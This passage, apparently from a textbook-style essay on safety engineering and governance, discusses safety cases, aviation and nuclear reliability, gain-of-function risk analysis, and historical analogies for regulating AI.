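| Evidence | Why each step of the argument is true | Test results, a red team's report and expert advice on which abilities would be dangerous |
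| Scope | Where and for how long the case holds | Public access with monitoring, until improvements exceed a stated margin |

The reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. The developer must list the tests and explain why passing them implies that the objectives are met. That would be very difficult in this example. A developer relying only on a clean record would need 30 million trouble-free years to support the objective, so the case depends almost entirely on the argument that the model lacks the ability to do harm. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to provide reliable assurance for much more dangerous future systems.

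A safety case can also make a dangerous system look safe. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the writers of the aircraft's recent safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for over 30 years. He found that they had treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this assumption and had missed the fire hazard, which careful work would have revealed.

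Buhl and colleagues report that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do. Such evidence would be hard to collect because the accidents that safety cases are meant to prevent are rare. The critics they cite include Nancy Leveson, who developed the method of searching for unsafe control actions. An engineer who has to argue that a system is safe will naturally look for supporting evidence, and may stop once there is enough for the document.

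### The 2026 critique of AI safety cases

Feakins and colleagues, who come from the tradition of safety engineering, think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. In most proposed AI safety cases, the developer tests a finished model, finds no unacceptable danger and argues that it is safe to deploy. Feakins and colleagues argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that tests such as firing birds into it are only one part of the safety argument. They want a safety case to begin before training and continue until the developer retires the model, recording each hazard and what the developer did about it. Otherwise it risks becoming what safety engineers call "paper safety", documentation that does not make the system safer.

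They also criticise particular proposals. One offers evidence for the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but no argument for why the evidence supports the claim. Others split the safety case for one system into separate cases, such as one for the first stage of training, which makes it harder to see how the stages affect each other.

The criticism of release-only safety cases is a good one, since testing only the finished GPT-6.2 Astra would have missed the gap that SecureBio found. It is slightly unfair to Buhl and colleagues, who say that developers in some industries write a safety case before building the system and keep updating it, and that one could inform a decision to start training. A longer record also does not solve the hardest problem, which is that AI developers often cannot say how much safer a model becomes when they remove dangerous material from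 its training data. An aerospace engineer, by contrast, can calculate how much a thicker blade reduces the risk. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect many quantitative methods from other industries to work poorly for AI.

### Who should review a safety case

Buhl and colleagues describe a process in which the developer writes the safety case, someone else reviews it, and a third party, such as a company's board or a regulator, decides. Sometimes a regulator both reviews the safety case and decides, as Britain's nuclear regulator does. Behrens and Özcan found that AI, by contrast, still relied mainly on companies governing themselves.

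An outside reviewer needs the time and knowledge to find mistakes. The Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, which Haddon-Cave criticised for supporting the work without properly checking it. Reviewers also need to be free of conflicting aims. When Piper Alpha exploded, the same government department was responsible for both offshore safety and encouraging oil production. Cullen had the safety work moved to the Health and Safety Executive.

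For an extreme risk, the reviewer should have access to the system as well as the document, and the developer should not be able to choose a more lenient reviewer. Someone should also be assigned to argue that the system is dangerous. Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" to encourage this attitude, and some AI researchers have proposed that reviewers consider a risk case alongside the developer's safety case. Ord and colleagues recommended much the same for particle colliders. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence examined risk cases and rejected them, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, but neither point shows that using both would fail.

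The reviewer must also have the power to stop a launch. Thiokol's engineers had the knowledge and gave the right advice, but the people who could overrule them were under pressure from a customer who wanted to fly.

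## When a safety practice works outside its own industry

Safety cases began in Britain's nuclear industry and spread to oil platforms. Transfer here means using a method developed for one technology to analyse or regulate another. It saves people from having to develop a new method for each technology. But a method may have worked in its first industry because of conditions that the next one lacks.

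In *The Aviation Paradox*, the sociologist John Downer (2017) argues that nuclear reactors cannot copy aviation's success by adopting its formal assessment practices, because those practices are not what made airliners safe. He begins with a manager in Chinese infrastructure who told a forum on nuclear energy that the practices behind safe air travel would work for reactors too. The comparison sounds reasonable because both machines are complex and must rarely fail, and in the United States each has its own federal regulator, which assesses new designs before anyone may use them.

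### Birds, ash and shrapnel

The Federal Aviation Administration requires each safety-critical system on an airliner to average at least a billion hours between failures. No affordable test could demonstrate that, so engineers test the individual parts and rely on backups that take over when parts fail. They then multiply the failure probabilities, as nuclear analysts do for backup pumps.

The value of an aircraft test depends on how closely it resembles real flights. To check that an engine can survive hitting birds, for example, testers run it at full power and fire birds into it from a cannon. They use freshly killed birds because thawed ones have lost moisture, but engineers still disagree about which species to use, how many and at what speed. A test always differs from a real flight in countless ways, and somebody has to judge which differences matter, which philosophers call the problem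 of relevance. One wrong judgement can invalidate a claim of one failure in a billion hours, because a rare event that the tests left out may be the most likely cause of failure.

Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, describes two such events. In June 1982 a Boeing 747 that could have flown fairly safely on one engine lost all four over the Indian Ocean when volcanic ash clogged them. They restarted only after the plane had glided down out of the ash cloud. The industry had considered a four-engine failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of one as an instrument fault. In July 1989 the tail engine of a DC-10 exploded, and shrapnel cut the pipes of all three hydraulic systems that worked the controls, even though the designers had given each system its own pumps, fluid and power sources.

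Downer calls a disaster an epistemic accident when it results from a reasonable but wrong belief. Airliners are extraordinarily safe, even though they should crash much more often than the calculations predict if such errors are unavoidable. Downer's *Book Review* of a work on airline safety notes that there were 51 fatal commercial crashes in 1929, and that the same rate per mile today would mean almost 20 a day. By a 1998 estimate, a person would have to take a random flight every day for about 19,000 years to reach an even chance of dying in a crash.

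### How airliners became safe

Downer's explanation is that the FAA officially works out a new aircraft's reliability from tests and models, but its staff actually rely on how earlier aircraft have performed. They judge that the changes will do no harm and assume that the new aircraft will be about as reliable. Armies similarly learn how often a rifle jams by counting the jams.

This works only if new aircraft closely resemble old ones, which Downer calls design stability. Manufacturers have been refining the same basic airliner for about 70 years. They expected electronic flight controls and composite materials to save weight and fuel, but adopted them only after military aircraft had used them for decades. Other designs, such as a plane whose wings and body form a single shape, might carry passengers more cheaply, but adopting one would make a manufacturer's existing records much less useful.

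A stable design and a long service record are enough to predict how often an aircraft will fail. To make it fail less often, engineers must also investigate each failure and apply the lesson to the next design, a process the historian Edward Constant called recursive practice. After two De Havilland Comets broke up in the early 1950s, investigators found that stress had cracked the fuselage at the corners of its rectangular windows, a weakness that earlier pressure tests had not revealed. Airliners have had rounded windows ever since. Such lessons tend to be very specific, so many would become useless if the design changed.

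Better pilot training, weather forecasting and air traffic control have also prevented crashes, so the overall safety record cannot prove that Downer has identified its main cause. An airliner that departed from the standard design, but flew under similar regulators and in the same airspace, is a better test.

### Concorde

Little of the industry's experience with ordinary airliners applied to Concorde. It cruised at 1,354 miles per hour, more than twice as fast as any airliner flying today. That speed required an unusual wing, which meant landing at a steep angle, so the nose tilted down to let the pilots see the runway. Friction with the air heated the plane enough to require special alloys.

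Concorde had only one fatal accident in 27 years, but its safety record was poor because the 14 aircraft that entered service made so few flights. Downer puts the total at about 50,000, which makes the accident rate 20 per million, at least ten times that of conventional airliners. He concludes that regulators misjudged Concorde's safety and should have refused to approve it.

One accident is weak evidence for an accident rate. Suppose ordinary airliners of the period had one fatal crash per million flights. An equally safe plane would have had about a 5 per cent chance of at least one crash in 50,000 flights. Until the day of Concorde's accident, dividing its fatal crashes by its flights would have given a rate of zero.

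The way the accident happened supports Downer better than the accident rate does. In July 2000 a Concorde taking off from Paris ran over a strip of titanium, which burst a tyre and started a chain of failures. The crash killed 113 people, according to Harvard Magazine's *When Systems Fracture*. Himal Southasian's *The Concorde and the nuclear reactor* reports that Concorde tyres had also burst during take-off four times between 1979 and 1981. Concorde's engineers had the kind of warnings that help make ordinary airliners safer, but a small fleet produces few of them, and lessons from other aircraft did not cover a plane that took off so fast on such heavily loaded tyres.

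### The 737 MAX and the missing bolts

The Boeing 737 first flew in 1967, and the 737 MAX looked like another careful revision. Boeing gave the MAX larger engines and mounted them further forward, which changed how the plane handled. To compensate, it added software that could push the nose down in response to a single sensor. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, the sensor gave false readings, the software repeatedly forced the nose down, and the pilots lost control. The crashes killed 346 people.

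Keeping a design stable requires someone to decide which changes are small. Downer's *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* points out that regulators can demand more scrutiny for a new design than for a light modification, but can never define "light modification" perfectly. Boeing had a commercial reason to call the change small, because airlines did not want to pay to retrain pilots in simulators. The FAA had also delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees.

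Learning from the first Boeing 737 MAX crash was too slow to prevent the second. An FAA analysis in late 2018 estimated that, without a fix, the MAX might have about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency issued instructions to pilots but let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came less than five months after the first.

In January 2024, a door plug panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 climbing out of Portland, Oregon. Nobody died, partly because the seats beside it were empty. Downer, writing before the investigation had finished, thought this failure more ominous than most because it was so ordinary. If bolts were missing, the cause was not a hidden flaw in anyone's theory. The National Transportation Safety Board later confirmed that all four bolts were missing. Factory workers had opened the plug for rivet repairs, but nobody recorded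 this, so nobody inspected the plug afterwards. The board also faulted the FAA for not making Boeing correct repeated lapses of this kind.

Downer takes the incident as a sign that Boeing's culture has changed, but warns against drawing large conclusions from small samples. His argument implies that a good safety record can outlast the practices that produced it. Most airliners flying today are reliable because of decisions engineers made decades ago, so a company could stop making such decisions and not see its accident rate rise for years.

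### Why reactors are different

About 400 commercial reactors were operating worldwide in 2011. By the 3/n rule, they would have to run for 7,500 years without a meltdown to show that meltdowns happen less than once in a million reactor-years. Airlines make about 100,000 flights a day, so they need only 300 days to complete the 30 million accident-free flights that could support an accident rate below 1 in 10 million.

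The reactors also differ far more than airliners do. Some use ordinary water as a coolant, while others use heavy water or gas. Each type has gone through several generations, and even reactors of the same type and generation vary because builders adapt them to local earthquake and flood risks. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts in other countries stressed how little those designs had in common with their own. Downer replies that if an accident in one design is not evidence about the safety of another, then years without accidents in one design can't be either.

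Nuclear regulators therefore have to predict reliability from tests and models, which aviation regulators only appear to do. In *Empires built on sand*, Downer and Ramana (2020) report that assessments now commonly predict more than a million reactor-years between catastrophic failures. Planners then treat a large accident as too unlikely to prepare for. According to Downer and Ramana, American rules on evacuation zones and stocks of medicine are designed for minor leaks. Downer recommends that regulators examine the consequences of a major accident as well as its probability, as an American study did in 1957, and reconsider building several reactors on one site.

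### Replies from nuclear engineers

Collins (2022), a veteran of the British nuclear industry, accepts in his blog essay *Is Nuclear Power Safe?* that nobody can calculate a failure rate as low as one in a million reactor-years, because nobody can list every scenario. He guesses that the lowest rate anyone can calculate is about one in 10,000. But he denies that this makes nuclear power special. Every bridge or dam that collapsed had a design that engineers considered safe, and people responded by improving the designs and building more. The United States alone has recorded 1,645 dam failures since 1848.

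Dams show that the public accepts technologies that fail fairly often if the benefits are large. But engineers could learn far more from over a thousand dam failures, only 4 per cent of which killed anyone, than from a handful of nuclear meltdowns.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, agrees that the risks of nuclear power are hard to calculate but counts it as a success because strong controls made up for that uncertainty. There are few plants, competent organisations run them with several layers of safeguards, and hardly anyone opposes strict regulation in principle. The article cites a projection of about 4,000 early deaths from Chernobyl's radiation, compared with an estimated 13,200 deaths from American coal power in 2010 alone. These figures don't contradict Downer's argument, which is about what anyone can know in advance. Reactors could be less predictable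 than their regulators say and still be safer than coal. But the article concedes that a few decades may be too short to judge a technology whose worst accidents are so rare.

Downer also understates how much reactor analysts learn from experience. The failure rates in American risk models come from working plants, and Idaho National Laboratory's *Industry Average Parameter Estimates* describes an update based on the latest 15 years of data. The NRC also looks for near misses through its *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, which began in 1979 after a recommendation by the Lewis review. Analysts calculate how close each significant event came to damaging a reactor core. In *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, Hunter (2025) counted 165 event reports from 2024, of which 24 needed this analysis.

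This applies recursive practice to parts and near misses, which answers some of Downer's criticism, but it cannot confirm the figure for a whole plant. The analysts also use a risk model to judge events, so an early sign of a scenario missing from the model could look harmless.

A letter in American Scientist argues that engineers understand what can go wrong in a reactor, and that people at Fukushima ignored the dangers. If so, Fukushima was not an epistemic accident, and better management could have prevented it. But the safety calculation would still be flawed, because it has to cover plants whose managers ignore warnings.

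The nuclear industry's most constructive reply is that reactors need not vary so much. The World Nuclear Association's *Aviation Licensing and Lifetime Management* recommends learning from how aviation handles design changes. An aircraft's original designer helps respond to safety problems for as long as the type flies. After a serious event, the regulator in the designer's country can order a remedy, and other national regulators have to apply it to every aircraft of that type.

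Nuclear suppliers have no such lasting responsibility, so reactors of the same model gradually diverge. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear plant design needs blue sky approach* gives the example of emergency vents on reactors of the type that melted down at Fukushima. Each operator had improved the vents according to its own preferences. In a later report, the World Nuclear Association admitted that progress towards standard designs had been limited.

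The drawback of standard designs is that one flaw can affect every copy. France built more than 50 reactors to a few designs. In late 2021 their operator found cracks in the safety pipework of some of them, and by the following spring about a dozen were out of service for checks or repairs. A country cannot quickly replace a dozen reactors the way an airline can often replace a grounded plane with another model.

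### Conditions for transfer

Downer's comparison and the replies to it suggest six conditions under which an industry can learn its way to safety as aviation did.

| Condition | Why it matters | Airliners | Power reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many similar units | Experience adds up quickly enough to measure the failure rate | Thousands of nearly identical aircraft | About 400 in 2011, of many designs |
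| Frequent small failures | Engineers can find faults before they cause a disaster | Yes | Yes, mostly in components |
| Survivable accidents | Society can bear the cost of the lesson | A crash rarely kills more than a few hundred people | A meltdown can force people out of a whole region |
| Slow design change | Old lessons still apply | The same basic design for about 70 years | Even plants of the same model differ |
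| Open reporting | One operator's mistake can teach the others | Investigators publish their findings | American plants must report significant events |
| A regulator able to check | Someone outside the company can find what it missed | Yes, but the MAX revealed serious gaps | It can inspect a plant but cannot confirm its total risk |

Not every practice needs all six conditions, so anyone who wants to borrow one should first work out which conditions it depends on. Near-miss reporting works without a large fleet if small failures are common and people admit to them, which is why the nuclear industry could adopt it. Regulators need many similar units and slow design change to predict a very low accident rate from past service, and reactors have neither.

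The conditions can also conflict with safety. Slow design change preserves bad designs as well as good ones. If the first version of a technology is dangerous, engineers may have to replace it even though they will lose much of what they have learned.

### Trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky drew a general principle from the kind of learning that made aviation safe. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he attacked the strict version of the precautionary principle. He argued that people discover many dangers only by using things, so a society that forbids trials also loses the knowledge and wealth that would have made it safer. He preferred running many small trials, with resources in reserve to recover from mistakes, to trying to foresee every danger. The Comet supports his case, since flying it revealed a weakness that the pressure tests had missed.

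However, some mistakes are irreversible. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how governments let millions of dirty cars onto the roads before making manufacturers clean them up. The article counts this as a success only "if nature is sufficiently forgiving", because damage that builds up before the controls arrive might be permanent. Extreme risks are by definition too dangerous to learn about this way.

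Wildavsky's small trials can still help with part of an extreme risk. Engineers can let a pump fail on a test bench a hundred times and apply the results to a reactor. But the small failure has to resemble the large one. Staff who clean up a spill of harmless bacteria learn something about their laboratory's cleaning procedures, but not about how fast a new influenza virus would spread through a city.

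Waiting for evidence causes another problem, which the British historian of science David Collingridge described. When a technology is new, nobody knows enough about its harms to regulate it well. By the time the harms are clear, businesses and users depend on the technology and resist control. Civil aviation largely avoids this Collingridge dilemma because aircraft designs change slowly enough for people to learn their risks, and regulators can still ground an entire fleet.

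According to the same article, the dilemma is much milder when a new technology causes a familiar kind of harm. A new kind of engine, for example, may emit pollutants that regulators already understand and can limit from the start. Chlorofluorocarbons were harder to deal with because they were already widely used when chemists discovered in the 1970s that they destroy the ozone layer. Governments can have strong control over scientific research even when they know very little about its consequences, because they fund much of it and can stop.

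### Borrowed error rates in virus laboratories

In October 2014 the American government suspended funding for some gain-of-function research on influenza and on the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new abilities, and the disputed studies aimed to make dangerous influenza viruses spread between mammals. Supporters hoped to learn which natural strains to watch for. The government commissioned Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, to assess the risks and benefits.

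Independent experts' estimates of the chance that a laboratory working with dangerous viruses would start a pandemic differed widely. In December 2014, the public health researchers Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby used records of past infections among laboratory workers to estimate a chance of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 for each year of such work in one laboratory. Ron Fouchier, whose laboratory in Rotterdam had modified a bird flu virus so that it spread between ferrets, took his laboratory's extra safeguards into account and estimated a chance many orders of magnitude lower. The infections that Lipsitch and Inglesby counted may have happened in laboratories less careful than Fouchier's, but nobody had measured the combined effect of his safeguards.

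Gryphon's *Risk and Benefit Analysis of Gain of Function Research* (2016) used probabilistic risk assessment for accidents. The analysts traced the chains of events by which a laboratory mishap, such as a spill or a torn glove, could lead to an infection outside the laboratory. They then modelled whether the outbreak would die out or become a pandemic, and how many people it would kill. They relied less on numbers to assess theft and deliberate misuse, drawing on past incidents. They described the benefits qualitatively after reading the research and interviewing scientists.

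Laboratories had no good data on how often their staff made mistakes, so besides the method, the analysts borrowed error rates from other industries, including nuclear power. Downer's reason for doubting tests is also a reason to doubt these rates. An operator reading a dial in a control room may make mistakes at a very different rate from a technician handling an infected ferret through two pairs of gloves.

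The analysts concluded that they knew too little about human error in laboratories to say how often accidents would infect someone. They therefore concentrated on how much riskier a modified virus would be than an unmodified one. If f is the number of laboratory infections a year, q the chance that one of them starts a pandemic and D the number of deaths that would follow, the expected deaths per year are f × q × D. For the modified virus (1) and the original (0), the ratio is

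(f × q₁ × D₁) ÷ (f × q₀ × D₀) = (q₁ × D₁) ÷ (q₀ × D₀)

The unknown f cancels out, provided that staff are equally likely to catch either virus.

The ratio can show which experiments deserve the most caution, but not whether any of them is safe enough. A virus ten times as dangerous as the original might raise expected deaths from 0.001 to 0.01 a year, or from 100 to 1,000. The National Research Council committee had criticised the government's relative rankings of bioterrorism risks for the same reason. Officials also had no common scale for comparing a ratio of risks with a written account of benefits.

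Lynn Klotz, of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, later examined reports of incidents that might have exposed workers in high-containment laboratories, and attributed at least two-thirds of the incidents to human error. If that is right, human error was the most common cause of accidents, and also the cause on which the analysts had the least reliable data.

Virus laboratories meet some of the conditions that helped aviation learn from accidents, because there are many laboratories and small accidents are common. But the United States had no single system for reporting those accidents, so laboratories might learn nothing from one another's mistakes. Slow design change is impossible in this kind of research, because its purpose is to make a virus that behaves in a new way. Most laboratory infections would go no further than the worker, but the most serious one might spread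 around the world.

Some of the missing data would be easy to collect. A laboratory could have its technicians take off gloves coated in fluorescent dye a thousand times and count how often the dye got onto their skin. That would replace an error rate from another industry with one from the task itself. But nobody can safely measure q₁, the chance that an infection with the modified virus starts a pandemic, directly, because that would mean letting the virus spread among people.

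## What can be learned from historical cases

When an experiment would be too dangerous, people look to similar past events. Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, recalls that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a precedent for regulating AI when he spoke to the US Senate in May 2023. The agency inspects nuclear sites around the world. The value of such a comparison depends on what it is meant to prove.

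### What one case can establish

A single case can show that something is possible. *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) uses Karl Popper's example that one black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white. Similarly, the DC-10 that lost all three of its hydraulic systems in 1989 disproved the belief that separate systems would not fail together. This is true whether or not the DC-10 resembled other aircraft. But one case gives little evidence of how often such failures happen.

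Evidence from inside a case can also explain how its outcome came about. BetterEvaluation, which publishes guidance on judging whether policies worked, describes a "smoking gun" test, in which a piece of evidence strongly supports one explanation and weakens its rivals without ruling them out. The cracks at the corners of the Comet's windows were evidence of this kind. If investigators had found none, metal fatigue would have been less likely but still possible as an explanation.

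It is much harder to show that a policy will work somewhere else than to show that it worked where it was tried. *I've been reading*, a World Bank blog review of a book by the philosopher Nancy Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie, gives the example of a randomised experiment in Tennessee, which found that children in smaller classes read better. California then cut its class sizes, but it didn't work. The Tennessee schools had enough spare rooms and qualified teachers for the extra classes, and California did not.

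Only this last kind of claim needs a close match between the cases. Cartwright and Hardie argue that the cases must match in whatever the policy depends on, rather than in overall similarity. A project in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu reduced malnutrition partly by teaching mothers about food. It had little success in Bangladesh, where mothers-in-law decided who ate what, so the project there would have needed to teach them instead.

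Researchers can sometimes generalise from one case if they choose it well. Flyvbjerg describes a clinic that wanted to know whether industrial solvents cause brain damage. It picked a workplace that followed every safety rule, reasoning that if workers were ill there, they were probably ill in less careful places too. This approach requires knowing in advance how the case compares with others. Flyvbjerg chose the Danish city of Aalborg for a study of politics because rational planning was unusually strong there, but found out halfway through that its business lobby was unusually strong as well.

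### Lessons for AI from nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and nuclear power. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched academic databases and the web for work in English, then followed up the reference lists. Each work had to be mainly about the risks or governance of AI, engage properly with a nuclear case or theory, and make recommendations. The works fall into four problem areas.

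| Problem area | Nuclear history used | A lesson that one of the works draws for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early development of a powerful technology | From the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first attempts at control | Do not leave safety research until the last moment, because secrets leak and rivals will be close behind |
| International security | Arms races and deterrence | Rival powers could deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening the necessary infrastructure |
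| International institutions and agreements | The IAEA and arms control treaties | Monitor computer chips, because software is harder to inspect |
| Domestic safety regulation | Regulators of nuclear power | Decide in advance which incidents developers must report |

Hatz's main finding is that these writers on AI take concepts such as deterrence from nuclear history, as well as models for institutions. The concepts can clarify how AI differs from nuclear weapons. For example, most of the scholars who considered whether AI competition is an arms race concluded that it is not, because AI as a whole is not a weapon.

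The reviewed works also draw warnings from history. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and one of the reviewed works concludes that rivals would reject any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. Still, governments seriously discussed giving up national control of atomic energy, so a similar proposal for AI is at least conceivable.

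Hatz argues that none of these uses requires the technologies to be closely alike. This is clearly right about concepts and options, but a warning requires the politics to be similar, even if the technologies are not. The Baruch Plan, for example, is a useful warning about AI only if rivals would again distrust whoever was ahead. The review reports what the writers concluded but does not test whether they were right. It also includes only works that use nuclear history, so it cannot show how many researchers tried the comparison and gave it up.

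### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), object that AI is a general-purpose technology, useful in almost every industry, while the most important use of nuclear technology is the bomb. They also argue that AI has no equivalent of plutonium or enriched uranium. The system that limits the spread of nuclear weapons works like an export cartel, which needs to control something that nobody else can get. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent, but smugglers have taken large numbers of them into China, other manufacturers may catch up, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

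Horowitz and Kahn's remaining objection is that AI's strategic advantage grows gradually with performance, whereas even an old and crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position. It therefore makes sense to ask whether a country has a nuclear weapon, but less sense to ask whether it has AI. They accept that superintelligence might also transform a country's position.

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, add that nuclear technology has clear lines between peaceful and military use. A power station can run without enriching uranium to bomb grade, but a single AI system could help one person design a medicine and another make a nerve agent. They are more hopeful than Horowitz and Kahn about chips, which they see as a finite input that governments can restrict, at least for the most advanced models.

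Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, thinks this account makes nuclear control look easier than it was. Most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were disputes about the line between peaceful and military use, which governments drew through long negotiation. Several of the system's founders doubted that they could stop the bomb from spreading at all. It took more than a decade after 1945 to set up the first international nuclear authority, so the common story that the shock of Hiroshima persuaded leaders to act is too simple.

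These objections are strongest against proposals for an "IAEA for AI", because inspectors need something to count. They hardly affect the lesson about leaking secrets. The critics also rely on analogies. Horowitz and Kahn recommend learning from medicines regulation, civil aviation and the law of the sea. Klyman and Piliero suggest the American–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, which restricts how warships behave and so still applies when the ships change. Anyone copying these arrangements would also need to check whether the conditions they depend on hold for AI.

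### Four technologies, four policies

Vermeer's *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024), a study for RAND, compares AI with four earlier technologies: nuclear technology, the internet, genetic engineering and encryption. It treats encryption mainly as a warning and the other three as possible models. If AI is very dangerous, expensive to develop and dependent on physical equipment that inspectors can monitor, Vermeer suggests a broad international system like the nuclear one. If the risks are small, private bodies could set the standards, as they do for the internet. If AI is dangerous but easy to develop, the better model may be genetic engineering, where researchers agreed on limits among themselves.

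| Technology | Serious security or safety risks | Civil and military uses | Hard to enter the field | Physical assets to control | Result, in Vermeer's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly successful |
| Internet | No | Yes | Less so over time | Yes | Mostly successful |
| Encryption | Yes | Yes | No | No | Failed |
| Genetic engineering (in the 1970s) | Yes | No | No | Yes | Successful |

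Encryption is the only technology in the table without physical assets to control, and the only failure. The lack of assets may explain the failure, and Vermeer warns governments against relying on control of software. But Vermeer also blames the loss of agreement between government, researchers and industry, and a policy that set national security against commercial success, and one failure is not enough to establish which explanation matters most.

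Four yes-or-no traits can combine in 16 ways, and four technologies can cover only four of them. The comparison between aviation and nuclear power has the same weakness, since two industries are too few to show which of six conditions made flying safe. Evidence from inside a case can help without adding more cases. For example, if letters showed that officials gave up because they could not stop people copying software, that would support one explanation.

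Vermeer chose these technologies mainly because influential people were already proposing to copy how governments had handled them. This is a sensible way to join a debate, but it leaves out technologies that nobody influential has mentioned. Gisselquist notes in *Paired Comparison and Theory Development* that political scientists often admit to choosing cases for practical reasons and working out the comparison afterwards.

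Researchers can disagree about the result of even a single case. Vermeer thinks the early internet may be the best example of government paying for research and then letting private organisations lead. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a missed opportunity. The designers built the network for a small community of people who trusted one another. In 1988 a student's program, meant only to count the connected machines, got out of control and compromised 5 to 10 per cent of them within a day. By then the internet was becoming difficult to redesign.

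The two accounts agree on most of the facts, but Vermeer gives more weight to innovation, while Bommasani and colleagues give more weight to the harm caused by poor security. Deciding between them would require knowing how the internet would have grown under stricter rules.

### Gaps in the record

People who study risk tend to choose famous disasters. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990), the political scientist Barbara Geddes explained why it is a mistake to look only at cases that had the outcome being studied. When she tested the arguments of three highly regarded studies on cases chosen without regard to outcome, all three conclusions changed.

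Studying only disasters can make it seem that managers ignored an obvious danger, even when most warnings were false alarms. Suppose that engineers warn against 300 of 1,000 projects, and that ten projects end in disaster, nine of them after a warning. Engineers gave warning before nine of the ten disasters, but also before 291 projects that turned out fine. The warnings were still valuable, because 3 per cent of the projects with a warning ended in disaster, compared with 0.14 per cent of those without one. A manager at the time had good reason to investigate, but could not have known which nine warnings would come true.

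Warnings can seem more reliable in hindsight because people remember the ones that came true. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 1976 article that counted 339 computer crimes and called for better security. The article looks prophetic now. They relied partly on documents from the time, which helps, but they chose those documents knowing what happened later. The danger was also real in all their other examples, which are tobacco, climate change, pesticides, building codes and seat belts. Readers would learn more about when to believe a warning if the list included some false alarms.

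Famous disasters are a poor guide to how often things go wrong, but they are still useful for explaining how. Flyvbjerg points out that extreme cases often reveal more than typical ones because they involve more people and more of the underlying causes.

Prevented disasters are harder to study. President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, named eight that might acquire them by 1973, according to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*. Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany were on the list and still have none. By Vermeer's count, only ten countries have ever had the bomb. That total can't show whether the controls worked or the forecasts were too pessimistic. Records of why Sweden decided against a bomb would be better evidence.

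Secrecy keeps other cases out of the historical record entirely. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but the public learned of that research largely through lawsuits. A company that hid a danger and was never sued may not appear in any history. Governments also withhold information. The United States classified the results of its 2006 bioterrorism assessment, and an agency that stops an attack may have good reasons not to say how.

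### Two histories of export control

Whether a government concludes that export controls could stop a dangerous technology from spreading depends on which historical cases its advisers have read about.

| | Nuclear weapons | Encryption |
|---|---|---|
| What governments tried to control | Mainly nuclear material, weapons tests and missiles | Products containing strong encryption |
| Result | Dozens of countries could have built or acquired the bomb, but only ten did | Determined users obtained strong encryption anyway |
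| Side effects | Countries could still use nuclear power | American companies lost sales, and deliberately weakened products left security flaws |
| Apparent lesson | Control exports | Do not control exports |

The main difference between nuclear weapons and encryption is that bomb-makers need a rare material, while anyone with a copy of an encryption program can make another. Which case is more relevant to AI depends on what the government would be controlling. Chips are closer to nuclear material, though the smuggling shows that they are easier to move. A trained model is a file, so controlling it would be much more like controlling encryption.

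The table also uses different standards of success for the two policies. Vermeer thinks the encryption controls very probably limited the worldwide spread of strong encryption, so they partly succeeded if slowing the spread counts as success. But if success means keeping the technology from the most determined users, nuclear controls failed when North Korea tested a bomb. Advisers should therefore agree on a standard before they choose their cases. For an extreme risk, stopping the most determined user may be what matters, which makes the nuclear record less reassuring.

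### From a past success to a new policy

In *Does this policy work here?*, a guide from 2025, Cartwright, Munro and Kelters advise policymakers to work out how a policy would produce its result in the new setting, one step at a time. For each step, they list what has to be in place and what could prevent it from working. A search for failures makes this a fuller test:

1. State the mechanism by which the policy worked.
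2. List the conditions that each step needed.
3. Check those conditions in the new case.
4. Look for a case that had the same conditions and failed.

Searching for failures takes deliberate effort. Charles Darwin immediately wrote down any fact that contradicted his results, because he had found that he forgot such facts more easily than favourable ones.

The best-known voluntary pause in research is a good test of the procedure. In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some feared that modified microbes might cause cancer. A committee of scientists asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments, and they did. In 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed on restrictions under which the work could continue.

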